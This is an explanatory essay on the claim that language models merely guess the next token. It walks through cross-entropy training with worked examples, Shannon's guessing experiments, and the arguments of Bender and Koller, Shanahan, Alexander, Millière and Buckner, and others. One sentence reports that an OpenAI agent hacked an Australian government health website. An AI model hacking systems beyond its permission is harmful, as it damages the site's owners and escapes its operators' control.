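# Is a language model merely guessing the next word? The claim and the objection that training produces more than its description says

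## What happens when a language model is trained to predict the next token?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Their developers first train them to predict, at every point in an enormous body of text, what comes next. The idea dates from the late 1940s. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace it to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter and told them the correct letter when they guessed wrong.

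Many people conclude from this that a language model is merely guessing words. This inference (the guessing claim) draws a conclusion about what a network does from how developers trained it. It is hard to judge without knowing the training procedure, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Tokens, weights and probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Developers derive the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, from a sample of text before training begins. They then keep it fixed, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, states that five of the models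 share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and the smallest uses one of 64,256.

In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are split more often. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens for the 12 words of a German title by Einstein. Some recent tokenizers instead have tokens that span several words, including the one in *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with a strong Korean component. "Predicting the next word" is therefore an imprecise phrase, but the imprecision doesn't affect the dispute about guessing.

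The network is a function that takes a sequence of tokens, replaces each with a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps. The designers choose the order of the operations, but the results depend on the weights, the adjustable numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has about 379 billion weights, and the larger of the two in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless.

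At the far end of the network comes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Large Language Models*, another chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. With a real vocabulary, the output is a list of perhaps a quarter of a million such numbers. Next-token prediction means giving a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, without singling one out.

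### One training step

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She poured the tea into the pot", and the network has processed everything before the last word. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the network currently gives "cup" a probability of 0.7, "pot" 0.2 and "sink" 0.1.

The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, by which the network is scored. In next-token training it is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. Here that token is "pot", so the loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. A probability of 0.9 for "pot" would have cost only 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 would have cost 4.61. (For comparison, a network that spread its probability evenly over 250,624 tokens would have a loss of 12.4 at every position.)

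The next thing to work out is how the scores should change to bring the loss down. Written in terms of the scores, with $c$ for the correct token, the loss is

$$L = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivative with respect to any score $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. *Logistic Regression*, the textbook's chapter on a simpler kind of model, arrives at the same rule: the error is the predicted probability minus the true value. For the three tokens that gives the signal (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). A positive entry means that the score should fall, a negative one that it should rise.

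| Token | Probability | Target | Error signal | Probability after a small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.674 |
| pot | 0.20 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.224 |
| sink | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.102 |

The last column shows the effect of moving each score by a tenth of its error signal, in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss drops from 1.61 to 1.50. ("Sink" gains slightly even though its score fell, because the score of "cup" fell much further.)

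The network computes its scores from its weights, so training changes the scores by changing the weights. Developers work out these changes with backpropagation, which became widespread after *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed what it could do. The procedure starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Developers average these results over many passages, then move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. They repeat this a very large number of times. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of text, then on another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen material with the same objective. *DeepSeek-V4* reports training its larger model on 33 trillion tokens and adding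 a second objective that scores predictions of tokens further ahead.

A text provides one such exercise at every position. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is the sum

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which developers usually divide by $T$ to get an average. At each position the network receives the real text up to that point, whatever it predicted before. If three successive tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to 2.41. That is also the negative logarithm of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, the probability that the network gives to the three tokens together. Lowering the sum therefore means raising the probability of the text as a whole, even though the scoring goes token by token.

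### What the score rewards, and what it leaves open

"Pot" counted as correct above only because the writer happened to write it. Over many examples, training pushes the network to match how often each token occurs, rather than to put all its probability on one token. Suppose that after sentences like this one writers put "cup" 70% of the time, "pot" 20% and "sink" 10%, and that the network assigns those same probabilities. The error signal is then (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) when "cup" comes next, (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) when "pot" does, and (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) when "sink" does. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these signals sum to zero, so there is no net push on the scores. Any other probabilities have a higher loss on average.

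*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) starts from the fact that, for a given string of tokens, the best possible prediction on the training data is the frequency with which each token follows that string there. For strings of two or three words, one could count these frequencies. But a string of several hundred tokens will usually have occurred once or never, so counting no longer works, and a network that predicts new text well has to get its probabilities some other way.

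The training step compares the network's output with the text and changes the weights. No part of the loss refers to the layers between input and output, or specifies how the network should arrive at a probability of 0.2 for "pot". Rumelhart and colleagues made this point about the units in those layers, "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task".

One of their demonstrations used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, written as 104 statements such as "Colin, has aunt, Jennifer". A five-layer network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the second person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate anyone's nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the statements, the network also got the other four right. When the researchers examined the weights, they found one internal unit that mainly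 separated the English from the Italians, one that encoded a person's generation, and one that encoded the branch of the family. The training objective did not specify any of these features. The result shows the difference between a training objective and a learned mechanism, which is the computation that the trained network carries out. The researchers knew the objective from the start but had to examine the weights to find the mechanism. The task was tiny, and the result is not evidence about what a large language model learns.

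### How a trained network writes

Generation uses the same list of probabilities. A program picks one token from the list, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's version of the example, the program picks "all" after "So long and thanks for", and on the next run "the" gets a probability of 0.77. The process repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end. Generation doesn't compute a loss or change the weights. From the second generated token on, the network predicts from text that includes its own output, whereas in pre-training it always predicted from real text.

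The program can choose a token in more than one way. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely token, so the same network and the same text give the same continuation every time. *Large Language Models* reports that the results tend to be generic and repetitive, and that most systems therefore use sampling, which means choosing a token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the tea example, sampling would produce "cup" in seven runs out of ten and "sink" in one.

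Plain sampling sometimes picks unsuitable tokens. Each is very unlikely, but a vocabulary contains so many that their probabilities add up. If they hold 1% of the probability at each position, the chance of picking at least one over 100 tokens is about 63%. The usual remedy is a setting called temperature. The program leaves the network unchanged but divides all its scores by this number before turning them into probabilities, so a value below 1 favours the likelier tokens. In the "So long and thanks for" example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 100, all four words are about equally likely.

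A model trained only to predict the next token continues text, which is not always what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example in which a model given the request "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." The first and broadest stage of training is next-token prediction over a very large body of text. Developers call this stage pre-training, and they call a model that has had no other training a base model. Post-training covers all later training, including training on example answers and reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that training on example answers uses an objective of the same form as pre-training but counts only the tokens of the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards whole outputs, for instance for a correct answer or a rater's approval.

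### Three things "guess" can mean

Writers often call this process guessing, and not only to dismiss it. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sums up pre-training as "guessing, checking, and updating". But "guessing" can mean at least three different things, and the procedures above involve them to very different degrees.

Anyone who gives probabilities because an outcome is uncertain is guessing in a mild sense, as a weather forecaster does when putting the chance of rain at 70%. Language models literally do this at every position, in both pre-training and generation. They can't avoid it, because the next token of a text is often uncertain. Even a reader who knew everything about tea couldn't have been sure that the writer would say "pot". Calling the output a guess in this sense doesn't settle how good the probabilities are or where they came from.

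The program draws tokens at random when it samples during generation, but not during pre-training. In Shannon's game, the player has to commit to a letter and is then right or wrong. The cross-entropy loss scores the probability the model gave to the real token, so the weights still change a little when the most likely token was the right one. During generation, sampling happens after the network has finished its computation, and an engineer can switch it off without changing the weights. Its effect also depends on the probabilities. Sampling often changes which token is chosen when the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but rarely does when one token has a probability of 0.999.

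Most people who say "just guessing" probably mean something stronger, that the model answers without grounds, like a student who ticks a box without reading the question. After the text "The square root of 4 is", one network might give "2" a probability of 0.95 because that exact sentence was common in its training text. Another might do so because small numbers are common after "is", and a third because its layers work out square roots. The loss is 0.05 for all three, the error signal on the scores is identical, and sampling works the same way. But on "The square root of 7,921 is", only the third could be relied on if the training text never contained the answer. So over a large and varied text the loss can favour one mechanism over another, but only indirectly, through the outputs.

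Answering without grounds, then, is not one of the operations in the training step or the generation loop, but neither rules it out. *Large Language Models* notes that these training algorithms have no way to enforce that the generated text is true, and a network can reach a low loss on much of its training text by learning quite shallow regularities. The description of training therefore doesn't settle whether a particular answer had grounds, which depends on the mechanism the network learned.

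Researchers can investigate which mechanism a model uses partly from outside, by testing it on cases where the candidate mechanisms would give different outputs, and partly by examining its activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing a text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations are computed anew for each text. Two common tools for studying them are probes and interventions. A probe is a simple model trained to read particular information from activations. For a story in which Anna hands the key to Ben, a researcher might train a probe to recover who has the key. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. An intervention changes activations to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the same story, the researcher might replace the part that seems to represent Ben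 with the part that would represent Anna, then check whether the model now continues the story with Anna opening the door. Minneker (2026) makes this distinction in *Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes, calling the evidence from probes representational and the evidence from replacing activations causal.

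## Who says this is merely guessing, and what do they conclude from it?

The first people to play Shannon's letter-guessing game were good at it. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon picked short passages the players had never seen and let them see all the earlier text as they guessed each letter. The space counted as a letter, so each guess had 27 possibilities. In one game, the player got 89 of 129 letters right (69%). Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where many continuations were possible.

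In a second version, players kept guessing until they found the letter. One player got 79 of 102 letters on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

Shannon was after a number, the entropy of English. This is the average number of binary digits, or bits, that the most efficient code would need for each letter. Suppose someone replaces every letter of a passage with the number of guesses it took. An identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn those numbers back into the passage, so they contain the same information. But most of them are 1s, and a sequence that uneven has a short code. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that the player found on guess $i$ (with $q_{28} = 0$), the entropy $F$ lies between two bounds:

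$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

For a player who needed one guess 80% of the time and two guesses otherwise, the bounds would be 0.4 and 0.72 bits.

Shannon then tried passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, varying how much of the text the player could see. With nothing to go on, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. Players who could see three letters got 47% right on the first guess, and those who could see 100 letters got 80%. For 100 letters the bounds came out at 0.6 and 1.3 bits, and Shannon put the entropy at roughly one bit per letter. If all 27 letters were equally likely, it would be 4.76. (Strictly, the lower bound assumes a perfect guesser. Shannon thought that slack elsewhere in the calculation more than made up for the players' imperfections.)

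The entropy of the text is also the lowest average cross-entropy loss, in bits per letter, that any predictor can sustain. A loss of one bit per letter means giving the right letter a probability of one half on (geometric) average, compared with 1 in 27 for a blind choice.

Shannon attributed the players' success to their knowledge of the language. Anyone who speaks a language, he wrote, "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language", including its idioms, clichés and grammar. "Guessing" became a criticism once the guessers were machines, and the most careful version of that criticism is about what knowledge a machine could base its guesses on.

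### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2018 Google released a language model called BERT, and people began to write that it and similar models "understood" language. In slides from a talk, Bender (2024) recalls long arguments on Twitter about this, and then a paper. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and her co-author Alexander Koller works on language technology at Saarland University. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

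Bender and Koller's argument depends on their definitions. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, or a set of pairs $(e, i)$ of expressions and intents. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$. Intents are about things outside language. For example, someone who asks you to open the window is talking about a window. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contain expressions but no intents, so they conclude that it has no way to learn which intent goes with which expression.

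Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a newly invented coconut catapult, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similar messages, and A may be satisfied. Later a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. They also got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when they typed a plea like A's into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019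 that was tiny by today's standards.

Because the octopus is brilliant, its failure can't come from a lack of intelligence. Bender and Koller make the same point about programming with a second thought experiment, in which a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never on the inputs and outputs of those programs. They argue that asking this model to run a program would be unfair, since the form of the code doesn't include how to execute it.

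They answer the objection that there is an enormous amount of text by saying that the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. They also limit their claim in ways that later retellings often leave out. The claim doesn't cover models that train on text together with photographs, or on data that label how one piece of text relates to another. They accept that real Java code contains unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, and that a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have partial access to meaning. They also grant that text-only models learn "some reflection of meaning" that is useful in practice.

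### Parrots and predictors

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), a paper mostly about other things, including the environmental impact of large models and the biases of text collected from the web. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" comes from a Greek word for guesswork.) They think readers supply the coherence themselves, because people are so used to language coming from someone with something to communicate that they read intent into any fluent text.

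The 2021 paper makes a broader claim than the one about the octopus. It says that a language model's text is not based on communicative intent, any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. Whether a network contains a model of the world depends partly on the mechanism it learned.

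Bender has since said that the phrase was meant to describe language models, rather than AI in general, and was not an insult, according to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, a summary of her interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

"Next-token predictor" and "parrot" are different charges, though people often use them interchangeably. "Next-token predictor" describes what a network outputs and how training scored it. It is true of every base model, including one whose layers work out square roots before giving a high probability to the right digit. "Parrot" describes where the output comes from: recombined fragments of earlier text, with no meaning behind them. A program that replayed whole stored sentences would be a parrot without predicting tokens. A model that parrots would also still do so under greedy decoding, where nothing is random. People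 who say a model is merely guessing start from the first description and conclude something like the second.

### Careful and popular versions

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, made the most cautious version of the case in 2024. He argues that someone who asks a language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. "Neil Armstrong" answers both questions well. But Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "the country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is, and that a model on its own can't check its words against anything outside them.

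Shanahan treats next-token prediction as an engineering fact about language models and grants that it can solve some reasoning problems that were not in the training data, though unreliably. Cutting and pasting fragments of text couldn't do that, so Shanahan holds instead that large networks can learn quite general ways of completing patterns. Shanahan also treats reasoning differently from belief. Logic works the same way whatever the words refer to, so a lack of contact with the world doesn't rule out reasoning. But to fully trust a bare model's arguments, someone would have to examine the network and find a mechanism that follows the logic. Shanahan thinks it is more reasonable to talk of belief when the model is part of a larger system that can consult sources or act in the world.

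The popular versions have fewer qualifications. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. According to *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works* (2025), they write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Harper allows that the guesses are informed. The criticism lies in the contrast with thinking, which Harper says the models don't do. (Kelsey Piper's reply, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, concerns the post-training that this description leaves out.)

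In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says that systems for protein folding, chess and chat are separate and were built for different purposes, and that putting them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. She classifies language models as machines that generate synthetic media.

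In October 2026, after newspapers reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health website, Norman Lewis objected to how they described it. In *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (spiked, 2026), he argues that words such as "thinks" and "reasons" credit machines with capacities they lack. When people say that an AI has goals, Lewis writes, they are talking about "success conditions" that software engineers specified.

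Most of the public seems to think AI does something other than guess the next word. Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a survey question about what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The largest group, 45%, said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the guessing option.

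The survey counted guessing as the correct answer, and it is clearly the right choice of the four. But people who picked it may only have found it the least wrong, so the 28% doesn't measure how many believe the model is *merely* guessing. Hearing that the system guesses usefully corrects someone who imagines a database, because it warns them that the reply may not come from a stored and checked answer.

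### The claim as an argument

Written out in full, the guessing claim goes roughly like this:

1. Pre-training adjusts the network only according to the probability it gives to each next token.
2. From such training, a network can learn only which tokens tend to follow which.
3. Producing words on that basis alone is answering without grounds.
4. So a language model is merely guessing.

The first premise accurately describes pre-training, though chatbots also go through post-training. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. One defense of it is that the procedure is simple and well understood, so the result can't be mysterious. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* insists that humanity understands language models "perfectly well", since the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working one in 200 lines of code. Those lines specify how to train and run a model. Anyone who concludes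 that we also understand what a very large network has learned is assuming that knowing the procedure is enough.

Bender and Koller's defence is much stronger because it doesn't require the network to be simple. They replace the second premise with the premise that text doesn't contain the relation between words and what they are about, so no learner can get that relation from text, whatever machinery it develops. If they are right, finding elaborate structure inside a network wouldn't refute the claim, any more than finding an elaborate brain inside the octopus would.

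Anyone who defends the third premise also has to explain how a language model differs from a student who has only read about the Battle of Hastings. The student relies on text too, but nobody would say that the student's answer about the battle's date has no grounds. Bender and Koller would answer that the student already knows from life outside books what words like "battle" refer to.

### Four conclusions and what each one needs

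People who call a model a guesser usually conclude at least one of four things: that it understands nothing, that it can't go beyond its training text, that its answers are unreliable, or that it can't have aims of its own. Some of these can be true while others are false. A pocket calculator understands nothing and has no aims, yet it gives dependable answers to sums that nobody has typed in before.

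The conclusion that a model understands nothing depends on a premise about what understanding is. Bender and Koller define understanding as connecting expressions to intents about something outside language. Philosophers dispute that definition. Someone who judges understanding by what a system can do with a text, such as explaining it or drawing the right inferences, would instead need the premise that next-token training can't produce those abilities. Bender and Koller don't rely on that premise. They suggest that if text-only training ever produced accurate translation, this might show that translation doesn't require understanding.

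The idea that a model can't go beyond its training text depends on the premise that the network stores and recombines pieces of text without learning any procedure that carries over to new cases. The phrase "stitching together" in the parrot paper suggests this, but the critics don't agree on it. Shanahan rejects it. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus could write new sentences like B's, though they think it would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with everything people might want to say. Bender describes testing systems on data they weren't developed with as standard practice, and criticises instead the search for a general algorithm that learns as flexibly as a person does. "Beyond the training text" is also vague. It could mean a new sentence, a new problem of a familiar type, or a result that nobody has ever written down, and a model might manage one of these but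 not another.

The claim that language models are unreliable has a mild and a strong version. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*, says that predicting the most plausible next word makes models "vulnerable to errors". This mild version requires only that the most plausible continuation is sometimes false. Bender made the much stronger claim in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes her as saying that when the output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions.

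"By chance" could mean two things here. Bender may mean that models are like the toy, whose answers have no connection with the question, so it would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions and almost never on harder ones. Her premise would then be that likely text and true text are unrelated, which anyone can test by counting correct answers. Or she may mean that nothing in the process is directed at truth. Someone who copies from a mostly accurate answer key without understanding the subject is right by chance in that sense, but is still right most of the time. Bender, Gebru and colleagues point out a separate reason for caution, which is that no person takes responsibility for whether synthetic text is true. That would apply even to a very accurate model.

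The conclusion that language models have no aims relies most heavily on added premises, because "aim" can mean several things. If it means a felt desire, the missing premise is that a language model has no feelings, and facts about next-token training don't establish that either way. If it means whatever the engineers specified, as Lewis seems to assume, then the model has no aims of its own by definition. In a third sense, a system has an aim if something inside it selects outputs because of where they will lead, as a chess program selects moves that lead towards checkmate. Denying that models have aims of this kind requires the premise that neither pre-training nor later training ever produces such a mechanism. This premise matters because people use the conclusion to decide how worried to be about AI. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), a summary of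 a National Geographic article, Bender dismisses stories of AI ending humanity as far from current reality. A mechanism that steers towards outcomes could affect how dangerous a system is, whether or not the system understands anything in Bender and Koller's sense.

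## Does a simple training goal mean a simple mechanism?

The guessing claim needs the premise that next-token training can teach a network only which tokens tend to follow which. The main objection is that the training objective alone doesn't support this premise. The argument goes like this:

1. Training moves the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss.
2. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, and very different computations can produce the same outputs.
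3. So the training objective explains why a network ended up with a mechanism that predicts well, but not which mechanism it is.

The three imaginary networks that complete "The square root of 4 is" fit this pattern. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) similarly describe next-token prediction as a way of acquiring language, one that implies nothing about how the model then uses that language.

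Some people go further and argue that predicting text well makes a complex mechanism likely. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence, because the three steps above don't support it.

### The comparison with evolution

The best-known version of the objection compares training with natural selection. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) jokingly suggest that humans are "just next-child producers" to argue that it is a mistake to assume a simple objective must produce a simple system. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, a criterion about as simple as predicting the next token. Yet it produced brains that can do long division, a task that doesn't involve working out how to have children.

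In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) adds the example of a monk who swears an oath of celibacy. The monk decides this with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. So a mechanism can work against the objective that produced it, at least in circumstances unlike the ones it evolved in.

Alexander also thinks the usual comparison is off by one level. Evolution produced brains that learn, and those brains learned arithmetic rather than inheriting it. On this view, evolution corresponds to the company that designs a model, and next-token prediction corresponds to the way a brain learns from experience.

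| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, favouring survival and reproduction | Companies, designing for profit |
| Learning | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| Result of learning | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a model of the world as well |
| Physical detail | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns in activations |

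Alexander bases the bottom right of this table on an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The study found that Claude uses geometric operations rather than a list of word frequencies.

The evolution comparison is a counterexample: a simple objective has produced a complex mechanism, so nobody can infer a simple mechanism from a simple objective. But it doesn't show that simple objectives generally produce complex mechanisms. Natural selection also produced bacteria, which are much simpler than mathematicians and very successful at leaving descendants. Since the objective was the same for both, we can't predict much about the complexity of the result from the objective alone. The environment and the starting materials matter too.

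That is also where the comparison is most open to attack. Hussain and colleagues concede that our ancestors' environment was potentially richer than internet text, and that competition for resources may have favoured cognition in a way that predicting text doesn't. An animal could die from misjudging a cliff, while a wrong prediction only slightly raises a network's loss. The researchers reply that people had reasons for writing the text, and a network that inferred those reasons could predict it better. For example, inferring that the writer of a complaint wants a refund would help predict the rest of the letter. They consider it plausible that next-token training could produce cognition this way, but say the question needs more research. The comparison with evolution can't answer it, because it doesn't show how much a network could extract from text.

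Backpropagation also shapes a model's weights more directly than evolution shapes brains, since evolution selects genomes, and the brains built from them then learn for decades. This may make mechanisms that don't help with prediction less likely to develop, but those that do help can still be complex. Alexander gives the example of a child who learns to add partly because adding correctly is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

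### Do brains learn by prediction too?

Alexander's table depends on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly uses a model of its surroundings to predict sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Someone who meets a tiger can predict the roar and the pounce only by knowing something about tigers, so learning to predict sensations also means learning about the world.

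If the theory is right, it creates a problem for anyone who thinks that learning by prediction rules out thought. Hussain and colleagues ask whether that person would also have to conclude that humans don't really think. But the argument depends on how accurate the theory is. Alexander calls next-token prediction a very close but not exact analogue of what the brain does, and admits that the account of how children learn addition is oversimplified.

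Separate research in psycholinguistics, cited by Gomes and Shyam, suggests that people use the earlier context to anticipate upcoming words as they listen or read, much as Shannon's players did. But predicting words while understanding a sentence is different from learning a language by predicting words, and Gomes and Shyam allow that prediction may not be central to how people learn.

Other researchers have compared language models with brains. They typically record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, give the same text to a model, and test whether a simple formula can predict the recordings from the model's activations. Hussain and colleagues cite work in this area as showing that training on human text can align models more closely with human brains. Such results have the same limitation as results from a probe. If a brain and a network both encode that a passage is about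 food, activity in one will help predict activity in the other, even if they use that information in different ways. A good match therefore doesn't establish that the brain learned by prediction or that the model understands the passage.

The likeness also has clear limits. A person can turn around to see what made a noise, but a network in pre-training can't choose what text it is trained on next. People also learn from pain, hunger and other people's reactions. They keep learning throughout their lives, while a model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Gomes and Shyam note that language models typically receive far more language than children do. These differences don't answer the objection to the guessing claim, because that objection doesn't depend on the brain being a predictor. Even if predictive processing turned out to be false, evolution would still be an example of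 a simple objective that produced complex mechanisms.

### Hammers, strings and next tokens

Another version of the objection is about levels of description, and would apply even if nobody knew how a model had been trained. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, gives the name "Redescription Fallacy" to the mistake of arguing that a system can't have a cognitive capacity because its operations can also be described in simpler, less impressive terms. Their example is the argument that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The same bad reasoning would imply that brains can't think because they are collections of firing neurons.

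Millière and Buckner consider such an argument valid if it comes with evidence that a system fitting the simpler description can't have the capacity. For example, describing a music box as a cylinder whose fixed pins pluck a metal comb rules out improvisation, because the pins are fixed. The description "hammers striking strings" includes nothing comparable that would rule out harmony.

"Predicts the next token" specifies the form of a model's output but leaves open how the network produces it. Millière and Buckner therefore think that a model's architecture, objective, size and training data often can't settle what it is capable of. They also want evidence from its behaviour and from experiments on its internal representations.

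Bender and Koller don't commit this fallacy, because they give a separate reason for thinking that text alone can't teach meaning. Their reason may be wrong, but showing that would take an argument about text and meaning, and the piano example isn't one. Hussain and colleagues explicitly exclude Bender and Koller from their criticism for a similar reason.

### When a thing acquires a new function

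Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why anyone who wants the most basic description of a language model would stop at next-token prediction rather than call it a number cruncher. They think "number cruncher" goes too far because developers adjusted the numbers to predict tokens, which makes predicting tokens the system's function, although functions can change.

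Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy, added colours and made moulds to go with it. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has since changed the basic product to lubricate better. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that Play-Doh became a toy but WD-40 is still a water displacer, because a new function requires new development as well as new use.

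They think language models are like Play-Doh because developers train the models further to answer questions and give advice. The argument therefore doesn't cover base models, which have had no such training. It is also about what a system is for, and a thing can acquire a new purpose without working very differently. Dyeing a wallpaper cleaner red to make a toy doesn't do much to its chemistry. Someone who thinks a chatbot is merely guessing could accept that its function is to answer questions and still maintain that it does so by guessing.

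Their other argument, about explanation, does apply to base models. They imagine one system that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first knows about no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. A defender of the guessing claim can easily reply that the two systems learned from different texts. That explains which subjects each one covers, but not how either system puts together a sensible paragraph.

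Grzankowski and colleagues compare this gap with one in biology. On the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which Richard Dawkins popularised, natural selection acts only on genes. Critics point to genes that spread by copying themselves within a genome, even when this disrupts the genome. Selection among genes favours this copying, but selection among whole genomes works against it, and a biologist who looks only at genes will miss the conflict. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators spread. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that next-token prediction similarly explains how a model assembles a paragraph, but leaves out the larger structure that makes it a paragraph.

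The weak point is their account of that structure. They say that a model learns "complex association networks among tokens", which include grammar and possibly meaning. Someone who makes the guessing claim might agree, since a network of associations among tokens sounds a lot like knowledge of which tokens go together. To refute the claim, one would have to show that the model learned something more, which the comparison with genes can't do.

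### "It is still predicting tokens"

Many readers are unconvinced by these arguments. One commenter on Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. The commenter wrote that later training shifts the probabilities, but that almost all the information comes from the base model. Alexander reports that others similarly described later training as extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction.

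The commenters are right that a language model outputs one token at a time, but almost any mechanism could produce text this way. Someone who plays chess by post sends one move at a time, whether they are a beginner or a grandmaster. "Next-move producer" accurately describes both, but we can't judge from it how well a person plays or how they choose their moves.

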